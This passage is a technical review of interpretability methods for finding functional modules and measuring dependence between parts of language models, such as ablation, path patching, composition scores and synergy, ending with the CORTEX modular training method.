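Yu and colleagues looked most closely at Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They found modules for programming, mathematics and writing whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 modules. When they asked for 20, several narrower modules, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming", replaced the "Algorithmic Programming" module they had found with 10. Writing likewise divided into creative, formal and professional writing.

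They read this as a hierarchy, which is plausible but rests on comparing names and maps of the neurons. Asking for more modules forces some to split. Confirming a hierarchy would require counting how many neurons in the narrower programming modules came from the broad one, and they don't report that count.

On the maps, the modules for programming, mathematics and science were close together. The linguistics and translation modules were often between the others, and Yu and colleagues suggest that many other skills draw on them. But translation exercises can be about any subject, so neurons that respond to them would resemble those for many topics even if no other skill needed those neurons.

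The modules also differed in depth. With 10 modules, the one for retrieving information and answering direct questions had most neurons in layers 1 and 2, while the one for algorithmic programming peaked at layer 23 of 36. One of the modules for languages other than English had neurons mainly in early and late layers. This would fit an idea that Yu and colleagues take from earlier research, that the model converts foreign text into something closer to English and back again.

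The names come from another language model, which received the inputs that activated each module most and described what they had in common. In an example with five modules, it found these themes:

- instructions that give the model a role or a detailed task
- short, direct questions
- text in languages other than English
- creative writing
- competitive programming problems

Short questions and foreign text are properties of the input and don't correspond neatly to skills. The search left out labels so that it could find modules like these, which fall outside the seven categories. But the modules' names describe the text that activates the neurons, and nobody has shown what the neurons contribute. To show that, Yu and colleagues would need to disable modules, which they did not do, and find, for example, that the model becomes much worse at programming but not at writing without its programming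 module.

The choice of inputs also reintroduced the categories. Yu and colleagues took 1,200 requests each for coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing, and kept only those that clearly belonged to one category. IterD did not use the labels, but leaving out mixed requests, such as translating a mathematics problem, makes the skills look more separate than they are in ordinary use.

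### Communities and parcels of learned features

Other researchers group features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in a model's activity, and its value measures how strongly that direction is present. A sparse autoencoder learns these directions by rebuilding each activity vector from a few of them, chosen from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, sparse autoencoders turn the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream into 16,384 features per layer, most of which are zero for any given token. Transcoders learn features from feedforward stages in a similar way. Features often have clearer meanings than neurons, but they depend on how well the autoencoder or transcoder has learned.

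*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026) maps networks of features, and *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts features into groups called parcels.

| | *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Source of features | Feedforward stages | Residual stream |
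| Text | One million tokens from educational web pages | Answers to questions from tests of 45 capabilities |
| Grouping | Communities within a layer | Parcels that can span layers |

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, the most-linked features and the larger communities had meanings that ranged across tokenization, syntax, semantics and word forms. Links between layers changed with depth, from directed to broad to focused. The abstract mentions no experiment that disables a community, so the evidence it describes concerns the network's structure and the text that activates it.

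Sun and colleagues discarded features that were rarely active or responded too broadly, and clustered the rest by their activity on different answers. Feature $j$ goes to the parcel $p$ with the lowest cost:

$$J(j,p) = 1-\cos(z_j,\mu_p)+0.01\sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell-\ell_j|$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activity profile, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average profile, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel in layer $\ell$. The last term is smaller for parcels in nearby layers. If a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with a parcel that is on average 10 layers away, the total is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. A parcel in the feature's own layer with a similarity of 0.52 has a lower total, 0.48, so the feature goes to that parcel. The assignment rule therefore produces some of the parcels' concentration in particular layers.

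The final number of parcels for Gemma 2 2B was 270. The texts that activated a parcel most had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another, compared with 0.433 to the top texts of other parcels. Written descriptions of the parcels also helped predict which ones would be active on 40 new datasets, more than descriptions of random clusters did.

Unlike Yu and colleagues, they then intervened on the parcels. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This resembles the damage test for a functional module, but it is partly circular because the links depended in part on how much steering each parcel had changed answers on the same datasets.

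They also tried to correct bad behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B by boosting parcels that were more active in good responses and suppressing those more active in bad ones. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 72.4% to 79.8% on one test and from 23.2% to 30.2% on another. Accuracy on three sets of factual questions rose by 3 to 6 points. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals on the first harmful-request test rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. The parcels can influence behaviour, but these experiments do not establish that disabling them would leave other skills mostly intact, which a refusal module would also require.

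Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, obtained more specific effects in Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a component. A prompt about the capital of China produced one component for China and another for capital cities. When they disabled the China component and boosted one for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja" instead of "Beijing".

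Swapping one country for another in this way worked 96% of the time, and swapping the requested fact, such as capital for currency, worked 93% of the time. With verbs, the rates were only 48% and 23%. These experiments show that features active together can form a group that controls part of an answer, although the search was not fully unsupervised because the tasks were chosen in advance.

Deng and colleagues also found that most components for a prompt had little effect on the answer, and typically only two or three mattered. The automatically generated descriptions of the features were often misleading. For components from prompts about Spain, none of the descriptions mentioned Spain, and some translation components had descriptions that referred to programming. Without interventions, the researchers could easily have chosen the wrong components or misnamed the right ones.

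### Active together or useful together

Parts can be active together because their inputs share a topic. Mathematics problems often contain both sums and typesetting commands, so a neuron that helps add numbers and a neuron that responds to the commands would be active on the same inputs. But disabling the second neuron might not affect the sums. Co-activation alone can't distinguish this pair from two neurons that both help add numbers.

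Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, addressed this problem in Llama 3.1 8B by linking neurons that influence the same predictions. For each prompt, they scored neuron $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = \left|z_i\,\frac{\partial\log p(\hat{y})}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

where $z_i$ is its activation at the last token and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next token. Like attribution patching, this uses slopes, but it needs no second prompt for comparison. They kept the top five neurons in each layer for each of 10 million prompts, mostly web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematical texts. Two neurons have a strong link if they make the top five for the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, then found the communities.

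Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. A community explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

- Disabling the community changes the prediction substantially.
- Disabling all the other neurons in those layers leaves the prediction almost unchanged.
- Disabling all the neurons in those layers, including the community, changes it substantially. Otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass.

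The second and third tests leave untouched a few of the 17 "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important for more than a fifth of prompts.

One community has six neurons in six layers and makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", disabling the six changed the predictions by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. Disabling the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four always-on neurons, changed the predictions by only 0.053.

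Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the new prompts, and the contributions of at least 12 layers for 3.3%. These explanations are partial because the attention stages and all the other layers were still working normally.

Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search on a million prompts with different scores. The communities found with their usual score explained 9.94% of prompts. Those found by ranking neurons only by activation size explained 2.72%, slightly less than the 2.91% for communities whose members were shuffled at random within each layer. The shuffled communities were hard to beat because they still contained neurons that the better score had selected. Even so, this is strong evidence that co-activation is a poor guide to which neurons work together. It doesn't directly refute Yu and colleagues' modules, which are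 based on activity averaged over whole inputs and are thousands of times larger, but it makes their lack of an ablation test more serious.

The communities also look very different from skills such as programming, mathematics and writing. A language model classified 5,281 of them using examples of the studied model's predictions with and without each community, so the labels describe each community's effect on predictions as well as its inputs.

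| Type of behaviour | Share of communities (%) | Share of explained prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Layout and formatting | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Grammar | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Copying, recalling facts and calculating | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Other | 5.3 | 2.5 |

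Most of these are small habits of language that few people would list as skills. Exceptions include a community of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 that supports multiplication. The model uses it for explicit sums, prime factors and conversions from kilometres to miles, which a list of tasks might well treat as separate. The method probably favours simple habits, though, because it examines only the last token before a prediction and finds frequent behaviours more easily. It could miss a module for a skill that develops over many tokens.

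### Choosing the number of modules

Yu and colleagues' objective cannot determine how many modules a model has. Qwen2.5 7B has 530,432 neurons, and the search used 7,000 inputs. With five modules of equal size, the balance term would be 148.5 million, and IterD reached 145.2 million. With 20 modules, the balance term can be at most 9.3 million, so the objective falls sharply however well the modules fit the model. The classifier's accuracy levelled off at about 15 modules, but that number may depend on its having seven categories to predict.

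Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 from 10 to 300 and chose the number with the highest value of

$$C = 0.4\,G + 0.3\,Q + 0.3\,(1-R)$$

$G$ measures how distinct the clusters are compared with those in random data. $Q$ is a language model's rating of the parcels' descriptions, and $R$ measures how many descriptions are redundant. More than half the score therefore depends on how well the parcels can be described. The best value, 270, is a convenient level of detail for a map, and different weights could have produced a different value.

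Shilov and colleagues looked for modules at several levels of detail. The best single level explained 5.7% of prompts, and combining six levels raised this to 10.3%. Adding eight more brought almost no improvement. Some behaviours seem to need larger groups than others, so any single division of the model will miss part of its organisation.

There is limited evidence that another run would find the same groups. Sun and colleagues repeated their clustering of Gemma 2 2B with 16 combinations of settings and matched each parcel with its closest counterpart. The average Jaccard index was 0.79, far above chance, and the lowest was 0.64. Changing the number of iterations made almost no difference, but that shows only that the search had settled, and a different random start might still lead to other parcels. Changing how much of the variance in the features' activity they kept before clustering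 mattered more. The published map keeps 80%, and its index with the version that keeps 85% was 0.725. Two parcels of equal size with that index share about 84% of their features.

Yu and colleagues report no comparison between runs. Shilov and colleagues' communities explained 10.3% of new prompts and 10.2% of the prompts used to find them, so they are not artifacts of the original text. But the search was sensitive to the choice of text, so a different collection could produce different communities. Running the search on two separate halves of the prompts and comparing the members of the resulting communities would show how many are stable.

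## Measuring how one part depends on another

The links in the Llama 2 network reflect shared skills, so they do not measure how much one part depends on another. Two parts can serve the same skills without exchanging any information, and they can exchange information while serving different skills. For example, a neuron in layer 2 that joins pieces of words together might help with nearly every task. A later neuron that responds to the names of acids might depend on it completely but matter only for chemistry.

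Researchers measure how one part of a model depends on another in four main ways. They remove both parts, change only what one part sends to the other, compare the parts' weights, or look for statistical patterns in their activity. The four methods can give different results for the same pair because each measures something different.

### Removing both parts

In joint ablation, an experimenter disables each part alone and then both together:

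$$\text{excess}_{AB} = \text{loss}_{AB} - \text{loss}_A - \text{loss}_B$$

The table shows three invented pairs, with losses in percentage points of accuracy.

| Relationship | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Each backs up the other | 3 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| B only uses what A sends it | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

In the second row, removing B lowers the score by 4 points when A is in place and by 12 points when A has already been removed. The excess is the difference between these two drops, 8 points. It stays the same if A and B are swapped, so it cannot show which part depends on the other.

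Accuracy can also show an excess when the parts are independent. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 5 in the model's raw scores, or logits, and removing either part lowers that lead by 3, while removing both lowers it by 6. The model still answers correctly after either removal but not after both, so the excess in accuracy is large even though the excess in the lead is zero. A negative excess in accuracy can mean only that the first removal had already reduced the model to guessing. Measuring the lead is therefore safer than counting correct answers.

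The best-studied example of backup is in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57 and that disabling the three heads changes the lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Disabling the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

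Testing pairs would not always reveal such a group. If any one of three heads is enough for a task, removing one or two of them costs nothing, and only removing all three does any harm. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the loss from removing a set $\mathcal{C}$ is the sum of the single losses and a separate interaction $I$ for every subset of two or more parts:

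$$\text{loss}_{\mathcal{C}} = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\text{loss}_i + \sum_{\substack{\mathcal{T}\subseteq\mathcal{C}\\|\mathcal{T}|\ge 2}} I_{\mathcal{T}}$$

For the 11 heads in the Mary example, that makes 2,036 interactions. These interactions can also cancel each other out. In the same model, disabling all 144 heads reduced performance on a task of this kind less than disabling only the 26 heads in the task's known circuit.

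Gong and colleagues avoid testing every subset by starting from a set $S$ that they already know matters. They disable $S$ and measure how much the effect of each other part $u$ grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = E\left(z_S - z_{S\cup u}\right) - E\left(z - z_u\right)$$

Here $z$ is the list of the model's raw scores for all tokens, a subscript shows what is disabled, and $E$ measures the size of a change in those scores. This measure takes only two runs per candidate on each prompt, and it captures the combined interactions of all orders between $u$ and $S$. With the three copying heads as $S$, it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated from the intact model and 50% for guessing.

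They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that did about as much damage as the real one at similar depths. Disabling the 16 best matches did not reveal the backups (40%), so the growth depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is damaged.

Other experiments have found both positive and negative excess. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports on heads that help models continue a repeated sequence. Disabling the five clearest examples in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition. The effect was smallest in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), where other heads compensated. In four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the excess was negative, because the separate effects of disabling them and disabling the rest of their community added up to well over the effect of disabling the whole community.

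The excess between single neurons may be mostly noise. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports results for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3 4B. The largest values were between neurons in nearby late layers, but they did not form a consistent correction to the effects of single neurons.

### Changing what one part sends to another

A positive excess does not show that A sends anything to B. A third part might be able to replace either of them but not both. Path patching tests one connection directly:

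1. Run the model on "The key on the table" and save A's output.
2. Run it on "The keys on the table", but give B the saved output in place of A's current one. Every other part still receives A's current output.
3. Measure how far the preference for "are" over "is" changes.

The second step is simple for parts that communicate through the residual stream, because the stream is a sum. The experimenter subtracts A's current output from B's input and adds the saved one. If $e$ is what the connection carries and $L$ is the preference for "are", the effect is

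$$\text{effect}_{A\to B} = L\left(\text{keys}\mid e = e^{\text{key}}\right) - L(\text{keys})$$

Unlike the excess, this measure has a direction, but it needs a separate run for each connection. Llama 2 7B has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and about 1.5 million connections between them if the later head's queries, keys and values count separately.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once by applying the same slope-based approximation to connections that other researchers use for neurons:

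$$\text{effect}_{A\to B} \approx \left(e^{\text{key}} - e^{\text{keys}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

As with neurons, this method takes three passes through the model per pair of prompts, however many connections the model has. On two of three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand, it recovered the connections better than an automated search that patched them one at a time.

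The individual estimates were much less accurate. In a small four-layer model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. In the worst cases, as the researchers moved a connection's value towards its value on the other prompt, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off, so estimates based on the initial slope were too large. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most connections and then testing the rest exactly.

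The approximation also works better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. In one model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact effects. In the other, the estimate was most positive for a type of change whose exact effect was negative.

*RelP* and related methods keep the same formula but change how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that this works well for connections between larger parts of Llama 3.1. An experimenter would still need to check some estimates against exact measurements in any new model.

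Patching a single part in both directions can also show how much it depends on the rest of the model. Suppose the preference for "are" is 3 on the "keys" prompt and −1 on the "key" prompt. Putting a head's "keys" output into the "key" run raises the preference to 0, a gain of 1. Putting its "key" output into the "keys" run lowers the preference to 0.5, a loss of 2.5. The difference of 1.5 is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. This head contributes more when the rest of the model is also processing the plural.

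Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that this interaction can change which parts look important. On a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads in the two directions were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the task with Mary and John, where the second prompt used quite different names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three things: how much the head's output differs between the prompts, how much the rest of the model's activity differs, and how sharply the later layers curve. A researcher can therefore compare the interactions of different heads only if the prompts are the same.

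### Comparing weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no prompts. For each head, they multiply its slices of the output and value projections to get $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head writes for a given input. They multiply its query and key slices to get $W_{QK}$, which determines where it attends. The score for how strongly head 1 can influence the keys of a later head 2 is

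$$\text{composition}_{1\to 2} = \frac{\left\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\right\|}{\left\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\right\|\left\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\right\|}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Transposing $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ gives the score for queries, and replacing it with $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ gives the score for values. All three scores lie between 0 and 1. If the stream had two coordinates and head 1 wrote only to the first, the score would be 1 for a head that reads only the first, 0 for one that reads only the second, and 0.71 for one that reads both equally.

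Elhage and colleagues tried this on a model with two attention layers and no feedforward stages. One head in the first layer scored well above the level for random matrices with the keys of several heads in the second. The first head attends mainly to the previous token, so it can tell each position which token came before. The later heads look for a position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, and copy what they find there. After one mention of "Harry Potter", this lets the model continue a second "Harry" with "Potter". The later heads did the same with repeated sequences of random tokens, as this explanation predicts. (The original chart of the scores contained a software error, which the researchers later corrected.)

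The score is much less useful in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. A rough calculation for Llama 2 7B shows how this can happen. Each head reads and writes along at most 128 independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream. If all the directions are equally strong, two randomly oriented heads score about 0.0156. If they also share one direction perfectly, the score rises only to about 0.0175, even though that direction could carry all the information the later head uses.

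*Talking Heads* avoids this dilution by splitting each head's matrix into components with singular value decomposition. Some heads then have very high scores with a single component of another head. Queries and keys in Llama 2 are a further complication because the model rotates them according to their position, which makes $W_{QK}$ a different matrix for each distance between tokens.

Even an accurate composition score shows only that one part could influence another. The weights alone cannot show how much signal the shared direction carries during a given task, which might be none for arithmetic and a great deal for translation.

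### Synergy and redundancy

Information theory offers a way to measure dependence from recorded activity. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the activities of two heads and $Y$ is something they help predict. Partial information decomposition divides what the heads tell about $Y$ into four amounts:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

Redundant information is available from either head, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two fair coin tosses and $Y$ is whether they match. Knowing one toss gives no information about $Y$, but knowing both determines it, so there is one bit of synergy. If both coins always landed the same way and $Y$ were that shared result, there would be one bit of redundancy.

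The standard measures of information give only three equations for these four amounts, so researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy. The amounts depend on which definition they choose.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of this method to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt, and they recorded the length of every head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much redundant and how much synergistic information the heads' current activity contains about their activity at the next token. They then averaged these estimates over each head's pairs and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

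Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern was absent from Pythia 1B at the start of training and appeared gradually. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered mathematics scores more than adding it to redundant or randomly chosen heads.

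In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training the more synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning improved performance on mathematics more than training the other half or a random half. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference.

These experiments may partly measure depth, because random heads come from all layers while synergistic ones are mostly in the middle. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Measuring a head's activity by the length of its output leaves out the output's direction, so a head that writes "Paris" and one that writes "London" can have identical activity. The target is the heads' own later activity, so high synergy between two heads doesn't show that any answer depends on both. The researchers acknowledge that using a single number per head is a simplification and that they left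 out the feedforward stages.

The most relevant finding for functional modules is that, in every model, the network of redundant links was more modular than the network of synergistic ones. Heads that carry the same information form clearer communities than heads that combine information. Whether a search finds modules could therefore depend on which kind of link it measures.

Recording activity takes little compute, but Llama 2 7B has 523,776 pairs of attention heads, and the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable as group size increases. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that a full decomposition over all parts is intractable, which is why researchers limit themselves to pairs.

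### Self-repair, rescaling and unnatural activity

When an experimenter disables one part of a model, later parts often change what they do, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced the output of one attention stage with its output on other prompts. A later attention stage often then contributed more to the answer, and late feedforward stages that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

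Most of the other attention stages hardly responded. This suggests that a stage strongly affects only a few later ones, which is encouraging for anyone looking for modules.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads in several families of models and on ordinary text. They calculate it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

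If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Some of it came from a few neurons. In LLaMA 7B, after one head in layer 30 was disabled, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of that head's effect. In a smaller model, different neurons did this on different prompts.

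Part of the repair is a side effect of the final rescaling of the stream. Disabling a head usually makes the stream's vector shorter, and the model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, the change in the score when no other part responds is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

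Suppose the token's score is 15 and the missing head contributed 0.5. If the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

These effects distort the four measures in different ways. In joint ablation, rescaling can create an excess between two unrelated parts. Gradient estimates and information measures usually come from the intact model, where a backup may still be inactive. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in such data. Composition scores avoid unnatural activity, but they leave out anything that happens only after damage.

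Repeating the gradient calculation after disabling the known heads solves much of the problem with backup heads. Gong and colleagues compared gradient scores before and after disabling the three copying heads in GPT-2 small. The comparison ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, about as often as their exact method.

Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the rescaling factors and avoiding zeros as replacement values, because zeros change the length of the stream most. Replacement values from other prompts are more natural but noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 of them for each measurement. Rescaling does not explain all the errors in gradient estimates, though. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small without rescaling.

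Neighbouring layers need a separate control because they depend on each other during almost any task. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first two thirds of the model, each layer tends to partly undo what the previous one added, and the average cosine similarity between their contributions is about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They found this opposition in five of seven model families and on nearly every token. A strong dependence between neighbouring layers such as 10 and 11 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that they belong to a module for a particular skill.

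### A study of Llama 2 7B

Llama 2's 224 projections form 24,976 pairs. Testing every pair on each of the 174 datasets that Bhandari and colleagues used would require about 4.3 million evaluations. With 100 questions per dataset, that is 435 million runs of the model, which would take about eight months on a graphics card that handles 20 questions a second.

The results would also be noisy. The excess combines four accuracies, each with a standard error of up to 5 points on 100 questions. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the excess could reach 10 points, more than the excess of 8 in the example above. Using the same questions each time or measuring the lead of the right answer would reduce this error. But with a threshold of $p$ < 0.05, about 1,250 pairs per dataset would still look significant by chance.

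The model's structure rules out many direct connections. Only the output and down projections write to the stream, and only the query, key, value, gate and up projections read from it. The writer comes before the reader in 5,024 pairs, so these can connect directly through the stream. Another 288 pairs are within the same attention or feedforward stage and interact by design. Projections in the remaining pairs could still serve as backups for each other, so those pairs would need a search for backups but not path patching.

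A smaller study could divide each dataset's questions in half, choose the groups with one half and test them with the other:

| Step | Questions | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate all connections with gradients | First half | 26,000 |
| Repeat with each of the 64 attention and feedforward stages disabled | First half | 1.7 million |
| Test 300 pairs exactly | 1,000 from the first half | 0.5 million |
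| Disable groups of projections | Second half | 7.1 million |

That is about 9.3 million runs, or 2% of the full search, and would take five or six days at the same speed. Leaving out datasets on which Llama 2 scores no better than chance would save more time and remove meaningless results.

To disable a projection, the experimenter would replace its output with its average output on ordinary text and freeze the rescaling factors. Unlike setting the output to zero, this can distinguish a gate projection from an up projection. Averaging over the dataset being tested would be worse because it would preserve whatever the projection does for every question of that kind.

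The 300 exact tests should include pairs with low estimates as well as high ones, to show how many dependencies the gradient estimates miss. The same tests would also check Bhandari and colleagues' claim that their links show which projections work together. If strongly linked pairs had no larger excess than other pairs the same number of layers apart, the links would reflect only shared use.

The experimenter would then subtract the average dependence for each distance between layers, sort the projections into, say, ten groups, and split each group into two halves for the final test. Disabling each of the 20 halves alone and every pair of halves together takes 210 conditions and gives the excess both within and between groups. Each group would also need about 20 random counterparts, made up of the same kinds of projection from nearby layers, so the groups must be small enough to leave projections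 for them. In Pythia 2.8B, the community in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, which left too few for a separate matched control.

The clearest evidence against functional modules would be if disabling a group harmed every skill about as much as disabling its random counterparts. If disabling a group harmed particular skills, but the excess between its halves was no larger than in the random groups, the group would still be a functional module, but one whose parts serve the same skills without depending on one another.

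A negative result would mean little unless the procedure could find a dependence known to exist. The experimenter should therefore first run it on the attention heads of GPT-2 small and check that it finds the backup heads in the Mary example. Whole projections may also be too coarse a unit to test, since each can contain specialised neurons for several skills. The experimenter would need to repeat the final test with heads and small sets of neurons before concluding that Llama 2 has no modules.

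## Models trained to divide work among modules and share some of them

When researchers build modules into a model, they know where each one begins and ends, so they can use the model to test methods for finding modules. They can count how often two tasks use the same module and remove a module without guessing which weights belong to it. They can also train a model without built-in modules on the same data and compare the two to measure how much the separation hurts performance. However, these models can't show that a model like Llama 2 7B develops modules on its own.

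### How CORTEX assigns weights to domains

Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, trained dense models to reserve some weights for particular domains and share the rest. Dense models use every weight to process every token. The method divides each attention projection into one group of weights per head, and each feedforward projection into one group per 128 neurons. Each group has seven shares, which start at 1/7 and add up to 1. One share is for a shared module, and the other six are for specialised modules, each with a fixed domain such as mathematics or law.

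The training signal comes from gradients. Every training example has a domain label, so CORTEX can calculate how each domain would change each group. If $G_k$ is the gradient from domain $k$ for one group, the scores for the shared module and for domain $k$'s module are

$$u_0 = \underset{p<q}{\operatorname{mean}}\ \cos(G_p, G_q)\qquad\qquad u_k = \frac{\|G_k\|}{\sum_q\|G_q\|} - \underset{q\neq k}{\operatorname{mean}}\ \cos(G_k,G_q)$$

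In an example with only two domains, the gradient from mathematics is three times as large as the one from law. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, the shared module scores 0.1, the mathematics module 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 and the law module 0.15. Training therefore moves the group towards mathematics. If the similarity is 0.8, the gradients point in nearly the same direction, so the shared module scores 0.8 and both specialised modules score below zero.

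The shares in turn control how much each domain can change the group. With learning rate $\eta$ and $\pi_k$ for the fraction of training data from domain $k$, the update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_k \pi_k\,(s_0+s_k)\,G_k$$

If a group has a share of 0.10 in the shared module, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in each of the other five, gradients from mathematics are scaled to 90% of their size and those from any other domain to 12%. The model does not use the shares to calculate answers, so once trained it runs like any other dense model.

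By the end of training, the largest share in each group averaged between 0.84 and 0.90. This is weak evidence that the domains need separate weights, because the training objective rewards moving a whole group to whichever module scores highest.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Meng and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on six artificial tasks, such as reversing a list of digits or adding two numbers. They also further trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on general web text, code, mathematics, biomedical abstracts, court decisions and WinoGrande, a set of two-option reasoning questions. The table gives averages over these six domains. In the "random shares" column, each group kept the shares it was randomly assigned before training.

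| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | Random shares | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | Exact answers (%) | 90.1 | 84.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Perplexity | 6.48 | 6.81 | 5.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | Perplexity | 4.99 | 5.24 | 4.39 |

CORTEX did better than ordinary training in every domain at all three sizes, with 12–13% lower perplexity in the Qwen3 models. Assigning groups to domains at random did worse than ordinary training, so separating the domains helps only if each gets the right groups. In Llama 2, by contrast, fine-tuning a matched community worked no better than fine-tuning similar projections nearby.

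The comparison was fair in that all versions had the same number of training tokens and updates, and the researchers chose the learning rate that suited ordinary training best. But CORTEX needed 18–24% more time per update and about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much peak memory.

The WinoGrande results are odd, though. Every trained Qwen3 model had a loss above 1.5, but a model that gives each of the two options a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Meng and colleagues say they measured the loss on the answer label alone, so either the models did worse than guessing or the reported loss includes more than the label.

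They also tested the Qwen3 models on separate benchmarks, where CORTEX beat a rival modular method in nine of 12 comparisons. They give no benchmark scores for ordinary training or for Qwen3 before the extra training, so it is unclear whether the lower perplexity makes the model more capable than ordinary training would.

### Removing a CORTEX module

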